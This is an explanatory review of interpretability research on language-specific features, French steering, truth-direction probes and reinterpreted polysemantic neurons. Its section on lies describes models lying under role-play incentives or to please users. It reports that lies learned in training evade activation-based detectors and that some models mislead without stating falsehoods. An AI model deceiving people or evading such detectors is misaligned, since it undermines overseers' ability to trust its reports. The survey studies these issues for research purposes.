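*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a related neuron in Pythia-70m, L3N669 (neuron 669 in layer 3), which separates German from English with an F1 of 0.97. Fixing it at its average value on English text raised the loss on German by more than 10 percent. The neuron lowers the loss on German partly by directly raising the logits of common German tokens. The rest of its effect passes through later neurons that complete frequent three-token German sequences only when L3N669 is active.

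Quirke and colleagues also found that a high F1 doesn't guarantee that a neuron affects the model's predictions. At some point during training, 229 neurons separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most soon stopped doing so, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

### SAE features that respond to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for directions instead of neurons. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored every SAE feature s for every language L by its monolinguality:

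ν = μ − γ,

where μ is the mean activation of s on text in L, and γ is the average of its means in the other nine languages. For example, feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has a mean of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai, 0.52 on Vietnamese, 0.18 on Arabic and zero on the rest. Its γ for Chinese is 9.86 / 9 = 1.10, so its ν is 15.41. For most languages, one feature in a layer scored far above all others.

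The score measures a difference in activation, so a high score doesn't mean that a feature responds only to French. A feature that averages 40 on both French and Spanish and zero elsewhere has a ν of 40 − 40/9 = 35.6 for French, which ranks it above a feature that averages 30 on French alone. Something like this happened in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the feature ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish. The score also depends on which languages are compared. Deng and colleagues included Spanish and Portuguese but not Italian, so a feature that responds to French and Italian would have appeared to respond only to French.

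To test what the features do, Deng and colleagues set the residual vector's projection onto a feature's direction to zero. Removing a language's top two features raised the loss on that language far more than on the others. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the French loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They call the features synergistic, but the same pattern would appear if either feature could partly stand in for the other, as backup heads do in the Mary and John circuit. The intervention also removes everything along a feature's direction, including what other features with overlapping directions contribute, even on tokens where the SAE counts the feature as inactive.

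Text that mixes languages can show whether such a feature responds to single words or to their surroundings. GPT-4o wrote five short sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and Deng and colleagues replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. A French noun activated the Spanish features more after a Spanish beginning than it did alone, though less than a Spanish noun did in the same place. The Spanish beginning also made the French noun activate the French features less. Both effects were stronger in deeper layers and weaker for Korean nouns. Five sentences per language is a small sample, but the result is difficult to explain if the features respond only to individual words.

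A feature with high average activation on French text can still have a narrow role. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes French-specific features in layers 5 to 9 as responding to word parts such as verb endings and affixes. Those in layers 11 to 14 respond to a wider range of function words, phrase boundaries and links between clauses. Someone looking only at averages over whole sentences could mistake several of these for "the French feature".

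### Making a model answer in French

If a direction makes French output more likely, adding it to the residual stream should change the language a model writes in. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one SAE feature in one layer switched Gemma models from English to French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese with up to 90 percent success. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how such steering affects the quality of the text.

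Zwirner and colleagues selected features with a score much like ν and added α × d to the residual stream, where d is the feature's direction and α its score. The model received an English sentence and a request to translate it that did not name a target language, so the added direction had to determine the language. They compared this with naming the language in the prompt and with an older method that activates language-specific neurons. In the table, the percentage is the share of outputs in French, and the number in brackets is BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference translation.

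| Model | Prompt names French | Language neurons | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99% (44.3) | 14% (2.5) | 92% (13.9) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% (46.7) | 42% (10.6) | 86% (16.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% (44.0) | 58% (18.0) | 99% (22.6) |

Averaged over all three models and five languages, steering with SAE features produced the target language 92 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for prompting and 25 percent for language neurons. The steering figure is somewhat optimistic, because Zwirner and colleagues tried several features for each language and report the one that performed best. Steering was much further behind prompting in BLEU than in language accuracy. According to Zwirner and colleagues, the steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly but then added meaningless text, which lowers the score.

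Steering did better when Llama 3.1 8B had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in German, Spanish or Chinese. It produced Spanish in 80 percent of answers and Chinese in 82 percent, compared with 29 and 20 percent for an instruction in the prompt. For German, the two methods were about equal, at 38 and 36 percent. Using both gave 84 to 96 percent. The prompt alone may have done so poorly because this was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Among answers in the right language, the steered ones were correct slightly less often than the prompted ones, so the direction changes the language while leaving most of the content intact.

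### Writing French and understanding it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that suppressing a single French-specific SAE feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, though it could still understand the language. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used here to test general reasoning, did not drop. The paper concludes that such interventions bias what a model writes without changing what it knows.

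The tests on neurons and on Gemma 2 features could not have shown this, because they measured the loss on French text. Suppose a model gives the right next word, "chaise", a probability of 0.4, and an ablation halves the probability of every French word in favor of English ones. The loss then rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every token. But "chaise" is still as probable relative to the other French words as before, so the model may still understand the sentence. A higher loss on French would be expected whether the model had lost its understanding of French or only its tendency to write it.

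"The French feature" therefore claims too much, since it suggests that everything the model does with French depends on this one direction. "A feature that biases output toward French" is a narrower claim, and it makes different predictions about what happens when one suppresses the feature:

| Task with the feature suppressed | If the model needs the feature for French in general | If the feature only biases the output |
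|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word of a French text | worse | worse |
| Translate English into French | worse | right content, wrong language |
| Translate French into English | worse | unchanged |
| Answer a French question in English | worse | unchanged |

If the narrower description is right, amplifying the feature should also turn an English answer into a French one with much the same content, and this is roughly what happened in the steering experiments. The feature should also be active just before the model starts writing French, for example at the end of an English prompt that asks for a French translation.

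The Gemma 3 result does not show that understanding and producing French share no components. Other features may carry the information needed to understand French, and some may also help produce it. To establish a full separation, researchers would also want to find a feature whose suppression damages understanding but leaves the model able to write French.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, give further evidence that models determine language and content separately. They chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the residual vector at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. When the successful run was a translation into English, copying the vector at layer 16 switched the output to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well.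 Content became available one layer later. On a reading test, copying the matching vector gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17, while vectors from other questions never did better than about 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing. Two other models showed the same order at different layers, though the transition was less sharp in Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the same study shows that a feature can have a carefully checked language label and still fail to control the output language where a dense vector succeeds. Qian and Scherrer selected three to seven SAE features per layer and checked by hand that each was related to the relevant language. At the layer where the switch begins, copying the whole vector or adding an average difference between runs put 76 to 97 percent of outputs into English. Suppressing and adding the selected features left the share at 0 to 5 percent,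 the same as without any intervention. These interventions changed only one vector at one position, so the features might still work elsewhere in the prompt or during the rest of the output.

### Two labels for feature 11149

People rarely test a label this thoroughly before using it. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE features, has two labels for feature 11149 of GPT-2 small, both written by language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "references to French-related entities or topics", and GPT-4o mini as occurrences of the word "French". Someone who finds the feature by searching for "French" might easily assume a third meaning, that it responds to text in French. A few sentences can distinguish the three:

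| Test sentence | Text in French | Topics about France | The word "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort sur la chaise. | active | inactive | inactive |
| Macron spoke in Paris about the budget. | inactive | active | inactive |
| The diner in Ohio sells French fries. | inactive | inactive | active |
| The cat is asleep on the chair. | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The sentence about Macron tests which of the two labels on the site is correct, and the sentence about the cat on the "chaise" tests the third reading. If the feature responds to "Paris", another useful test is "She drove to Paris, Texas", which should activate a feature for a list of French-related words but not a feature for topics.

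Feature 11149 can respond to particular words, but it cannot detect that a passage is in French or about France. Its SAE reads the residual stream before the first attention block, where a token's representation contains no information about the neighboring words. The token "pain" therefore gives the SAE the same input in a French sentence about bread as in an English one about a headache.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the same family of SAEs. They call a feature single-token if one complete word clearly dominates its 20 strongest activations. In GPT-2 small, 91 percent of single-token features are in layer 0. But only 1.35 percent of the features in layer 0 are single-token, so feature 11149's location in that layer isn't enough to show that it is single-token or to support the label "the word French".

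The tokens that a feature promotes are not decisive either. For feature 11149, Neuronpedia lists "French" first, with a score of 3.53, and "France" (2.31), "Belgian" (2.28) and "Dutch" (2.20) further down. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so words with similar vectors will appear in this list even if the feature never responds to them. The narrower label is the better guess on this evidence, and running the test sentences could confirm or refute it in minutes.

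Other entries show the same uncertainty. For a feature in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia has one label about historical treaties and another about foreign-language text, "particularly French". The feature promotes tokens including Dutch "klanten", Portuguese "econômica" and French "mécanique", so "foreign-language" fits them better than "French". A feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has two Neuronpedia labels that could both be right. One describes its inputs, French words in mainly English text, and the other describes its effect on the output, which is to promote "plus" over "more". Automatic labelling often covers only the inputs, but the Gemma 3 experiment showed that the difference between input and output matters for French.

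### Grammar that languages share

A model can also process French with features that are not specific to French. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each property and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer and estimated which SAE features most influenced the probe's prediction. They then compared the top 32 features across languages.

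The Jaccard overlap reached 50 percent for some properties, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages, the accuracy of the probes in Llama 3 fell to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64 percent, so that quarter was enough to cause most of the drop.

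These ablations only test what the probes rely on, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the features while the model was translating. This let them alter properties such as grammatical number and tense in the output. The result agrees with the earlier steering test, in which a number direction computed from English sentences changed the verb in Spanish ones.

These shared features could plausibly explain why Gemma 3 can understand French without its French feature. If features common to many languages carry number, tense and much of the meaning, the model may need a French-specific direction mainly to choose which words to write. A label such as "French plural nouns" is also unsafe if the researcher has looked only at French, because the same feature may respond to plurals in German and Turkish. Ablating it to remove a French ability would then damage the model's German and Turkish too.

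A label that doesn't mention a language can also be too broad, because the feature may not respond to the same meaning in every language. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features of Gemma 3 27B whose labels describe a topic or meaning. Each feature had to be active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. Choosing features that respond to the English original favors English, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. This bias does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, which spell the same words letter for letter. The features were inactive on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although their labels don't mention an alphabet.

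## The direction that separates true statements from false ones

A true statement need not look different from a false one in the way that French text looks different from English. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" differ by only one word. A direction that separated true statements from false ones on every topic would therefore be a more abstract feature than a language or a grammatical number. It would also be useful for checking whether a model represents its own output as false. Several research groups have reported such a direction, but each new kind of test sentence has changed what they can claim about it.

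### Facts with and without "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to label statements as true or false from a model's activations. The networks also worked on topics they had not seen in training, such as animals or chemical elements, which suggested that the activations represent truth in general. However, nearly all the statements were affirmative.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, and reached 81 to 83 percent accuracy on scientific facts. They then negated the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53 to 60 percent.

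An accuracy below 50 percent suggests that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Word association would fit this pattern, because the associated words "Paris" and "France" appear in both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

### The difference between two means

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried a simpler probe and included negated statements in some of its training data. They worked with LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and took the residual vector at the end of each statement, where patching had shown that the models gather information about the statement as a whole. If μ⁺ is the mean of these vectors over the true statements and μ⁻ the mean over the false ones, the truth direction is

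θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

To classify a new statement, one subtracts the dataset's overall mean from its activation, takes the dot product with θ, and labels the statement true if the result is positive. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, can give a different direction. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression finds a direction tilted to reduce the interference. This direction helps classify the training data but no longer points along the truth feature.

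In the two larger models, the direction transferred between unrelated topics. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", were over 95 percent accurate on translations such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'".

For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They added θ to the activations at the end of a false statement, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one by the probe's reckoning. With D for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured

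effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.42 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. This was the measured effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, with a direction fitted to affirmative and negated statements about cities. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. The direction from logistic regression had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 in the same two tests, although it classified the translations about as well.

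A control weakens the evidence from the causal test. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a direction to nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This direction classified truth poorly, yet its effect in the first test was 0.70. All the statements in the causal test were translations, and truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among affirmative translations, so the test can hardly distinguish the two. Classifying negated statements can distinguish them, because the likely ending often makes a negated statement false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", and for negated translations the correlation is −0.89. On datasets of this kind, the direction for likely text did worse than chance, so the truth direction does not just measure how probable a text is.

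### Searching for truth without labels

These probes all depend on labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they know. Burns and colleagues had proposed a way around this, contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The probe p gives each text a number between 0 and 1 and minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

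The first term pushes the two numbers to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reduce the contrast-consistent search loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could output p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every question that contains the letter "k", and the reverse for every question that doesn't. The consistency and confidence terms of the loss would both be zero, even though the probe detects only the letter.

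The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave movie reviews to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and used the probes to classify each review as positive or negative. When half the prompts ended in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed", accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only have registered whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so information about the review was still present but less prominent.

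Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar result with unsupervised probes on pairs of affirmative and negated facts. The probes were 50 to 57 percent accurate, and most had learned only which sentences contained a negation.

### A second direction that flips with "not"

Labelled probes still needed an explanation for the reversal on negated sentences. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the activation a of a statement contains two truth directions:

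a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the mean for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

To see how this can mislead a probe, suppose activations have two dimensions, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The difference of means is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4) over the two affirmative statements below, and (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0) over all four statements.

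| Statement | Activation | Score with θ = (2, 4) | Score with θ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The direction from affirmative statements alone separates them by a wide margin and gets both negated statements wrong. The direction from all four has a smaller margin but is always right. In general, the affirmative direction is 2(t_G + t_P), and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from the mean, so its score is

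2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

The probe therefore reverses on negated statements only if t_P is longer than t_G. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is shorter, it separates them by a reduced margin.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from affirmative and negated statements on six topics. Their classifier uses the projection onto t_G and a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences, because the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. The classifier was 94 percent accurate in Llama 3 8B on topics left out of training. It also transferred to German and to sentences joined with "and" or "or". They found the same two-dimensional structure in all six models they examined, which came from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had 7 to 27 billion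 parameters.

Much of the improvement comes from the training data, though. On new topics, logistic regression trained on the same mixture of sentences reached 95 percent accuracy, and a plain difference of means reached 92 percent. The second direction explains why earlier probes failed, but a probe can avoid that failure without estimating the direction.

The methods differed more on lies. Llama 3 8B played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and Bürger and colleagues sorted its 208 replies by hand. On the 104 that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, their classifier reached 94 percent accuracy, the difference of means 91 percent and logistic regression 79 percent. Most of the lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, so a probe could have detected the incentive rather than the lie. The model answered honestly despite an incentive only six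 times, which is too few to rule this out.

### Other models, question formats and layers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) whether every model has a consistent truth direction. They trained probes on affirmative statements only and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 when every true statement scores higher than every false one, 0.5 at chance, and 0 when the order is completely reversed.

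| Models | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Their criterion for success is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass.

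They also applied probes trained on simple statements to other formats in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes did better than chance on exam and trivia questions, questions about a passage in the prompt, and summaries of news articles. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and on the exam questions it made almost no difference whether some of the examples were wrong. Filtering the model's trivia answers with the probe raised the share that were correct only modestly, from 55 to 64 percent. The probe accepted 80 percent of the answers, so it let through nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

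Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. Earlier studies had mostly probed one layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked negated ones almost entirely in reverse, with an AUROC near 0, but in the middle layers it ranked them correctly. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed in Llama 3 8B, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction accounted for more. One would expect this order from the formula above. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in a LLaMA-2 model, where the directions separating true from false for affirmative and negated statements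 were first opposite, then at right angles, and finally the same.

Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing. Their result also makes the link with capability less certain, because Bao and colleagues used only one layer per model. A model could have failed their test because its general direction became dominant in a later layer.

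A probe trained on easier statements can also fail on harder ones. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations evidently contained some information about whether the count was right, but the first probe's direction captured little of it. The five-city sentences are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

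Even putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the result. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular, and in some layers a probe trained without it did much worse when it was added. The angle may exaggerate the difference, because two directions can differ in thousands of coordinates along which activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained only 56 percent of the variation in how well they transfer. Weighting each direction by how much the test activations vary along it raised the figure to 98 percent.

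### Lies, flattery and playing a part

Ying and colleagues tested probes, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, on a wider range of material than earlier studies had. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model answers a science question and then switches to a different answer because a user who claims expertise prefers it.

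The score was about as low on a dataset that separates literal truth from what the user expects. Each statement followed the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Since the user now expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies. Under this labelling, a probe that responded only to literal truth would score near 0 and one that responded to the user's expectations would score near 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither.

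A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists. But that direction covers only the kinds of lie in the probe's training data, just as the directions a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its training data. It also failed as a means of control: in Llama 3.1 8B, steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most domain-specific directions slightly increased it. The large effects that Marks and Tegmark measured were on how a model labels a statement, which may not involve the same mechanism as answering a question.

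Chat training seems to make a model represent sycophantic lies less like other false statements. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base Llama 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Work on deception detectors supports the same conclusion. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple facts, with prompts that asked the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on ten deception datasets. It concludes that such probes detect intent more than content. *Did you lie* compares models that lie because a prompt tells them to with 13 models that learned to lie in training. On prompted lies, detectors improved as models became more capable, but every detector based on activations did much worse on lies learned in training. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach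 to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss this kind of deception.

In several families of open models, one direction in the middle and later layers separates true simple statements from false ones across many topics, including statements that contain "not". This direction is also somewhat useful for judging short answers. The evidence does not support the claim that a single direction detects every kind of lie, or that the direction stays the same across all prompts.

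### True, or commonly accepted?

Even for simple statements, the direction may track a property other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the same data, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their uncontroversial statements, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between the two.

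The evidence is against the idea that the direction tracks whether a statement is "commonly asserted", if that means people often write it. Probes correctly classify sentences that hardly anyone writes, such as "Paris is not in Australia" or "fifty-one is smaller than sixty-seven". They also work on news summaries, which can't have been common knowledge before someone wrote them. Poulis and colleagues even found that a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25.

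All of these results fit a broader reading of the direction, "what an informed reader would accept", as well as they fit "true". Telling the two readings apart requires false statements that most people believe, or true ones that most people reject. Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on Chinchilla using questions about common misconceptions, and the probes did poorly until the prompt called for literal answers. This hints that the direction depends on the standard the text sets, but probes trained without labels are weak evidence about probes trained with them.

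Labels can reflect common belief instead of fact. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the scientific facts in Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable. On statements labeled this way, a probe that detects common belief will score higher than one that detects truth.

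## The neuron that fired for cats and cars, and neuron labels since

Studies of truth directions start from a property and look for it in the activations, while work on single neurons usually starts from a neuron. Researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a description that covers them. If they can't find one, either the neuron responds to unrelated things or nobody has thought of the right description yet. Both explanations have been proposed for one neuron in an image model, six years apart, and the same researcher contributed to both.

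### From cats and cars to V shapes

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out to explain image-recognition networks through their neurons and the connections between them. They described neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network Google built in 2014, as polysemantic because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The suspected cause was superposition. The 2023 essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description of the neuron.

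*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls neurons like this one a roadblock for the original project, because a diagram of connections explains little if nobody knows what its parts respond to. Sparse autoencoders were a response to this problem.

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the diagnosis. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that he and his colleagues had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. After looking again at the images for 4e:55, he proposed that they have one thing in common, a V shape that appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

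The new images fit this description well. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) lists fox faces and V-shaped flames among the things that activate the neuron. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics, 2026) adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit the neuron, and *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it doesn't fire for a snail's shell or a Doberman's face.

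The pool table is the most persuasive of these, since nobody would have predicted it from "cats and cars". The inhibition by round shapes also supports the V-shape description, because there is no obvious reason why round shapes would inhibit a detector for two kinds of object. The Doberman is harder to interpret because its head could also be called wedge-shaped, so the description needs some rule about which V shapes count. The reports also don't explain how the cat legs fit the description.

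A stricter test would vary the shape and the object separately, for example by using photos of cats from angles that show no V and equally sharp Vs in many kinds of objects. If cat faces still activated the neuron much more than the other Vs did, the new label would be incomplete. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The old description was therefore incomplete rather than false, but he rejects the claim that the combination was arbitrary.

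Cammarata suspects the same mistake was common. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a 2026 review of the reactions, Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. People had described these neurons by listing the objects. He now tries to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

### Growing offshoots or packing in unrelated things

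If the label is right, every image that activates 4e:55 contains the V shape. Cammarata's other explanation for apparent polysemanticity, recursive generalization, does not require a shared element. A neuron begins by detecting one pattern, extends to related patterns, and then extends to patterns related to those. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take the two for unrelated triggers, although each step between them makes sense.

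Superposition would also produce neurons with several triggers, but the triggers need not be related. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Features that rarely occur together, related or not | Patterns close to what the neuron already detects |
| How a neuron changes in training | A new trigger need not resemble the old ones | New triggers branch off from old ones |
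| Effect of having fewer neurons | More unrelated features per neuron | Broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars |
| Use by later neurons | They combine several neurons to recover one feature | They can use the neuron's own output |

Cammarata's evidence on each of these points comes from image models, except for the "iy" neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts rather than stranger mixtures.

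Cammarata also re-examined the one circuit that *Zoom In* had offered as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. Superposition implies that later neurons reconstruct the car feature from that set, but he found none that did.

These results make superposition a poor explanation for InceptionV1, but they are weaker evidence about networks in general. Superposition did occur in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The features in those models were unrelated, however, so the networks had nothing to generalize over, and the experiment could not show which tendency would be stronger in natural data.

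Recursive generalization has its own weakness, because people can connect almost any two things after the fact. A chain from cats to cars through "jaguar" would look as natural as the one from "iy" to "do it yourself", but according to Cammarata the neuron responds to shape. A plausible chain is therefore weak evidence unless someone has seen the neuron develop along it. Cammarata says he has followed neurons through training and that the pattern held everywhere he looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed its least legible neurons, which he describes as growing into adjacent territory.

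Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out, with better tools, to respond to something those things share. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses revealed words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr". The display had hidden this common element.

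### Three percentages on different scales

The essay drew attention mainly for its numbers. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. His new estimate for the same model, based on a random sample of 500, is about 70 percent, according to the Hindustan Times article. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, is about 90 percent, but this is a percentage of neuron poles rather than neurons.

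A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. Qwen's neurons are gated, like Gemma's, so they can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two poles push the model's output in opposite directions. GPT-2's neurons have no gate, and their activation function removes nearly everything below zero, so in practice they have only one pole.

| Model and year | Share | Out of | What qualifies |
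|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% | 307,200 neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous automatic measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | about 70% | 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | about 90% | neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

Only the first two rows concern the same model, and they measure different things. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron, then tested how well one could predict the neuron's activations from the explanation. A neuron could fail because it had no single meaning, because GPT-4 missed the meaning, or because the prediction was poor. In 2026, Cammarata asked whether a neuron has one main meaning, using much better AI tools. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough, since its margin of error is only about 4 percentage points either way.

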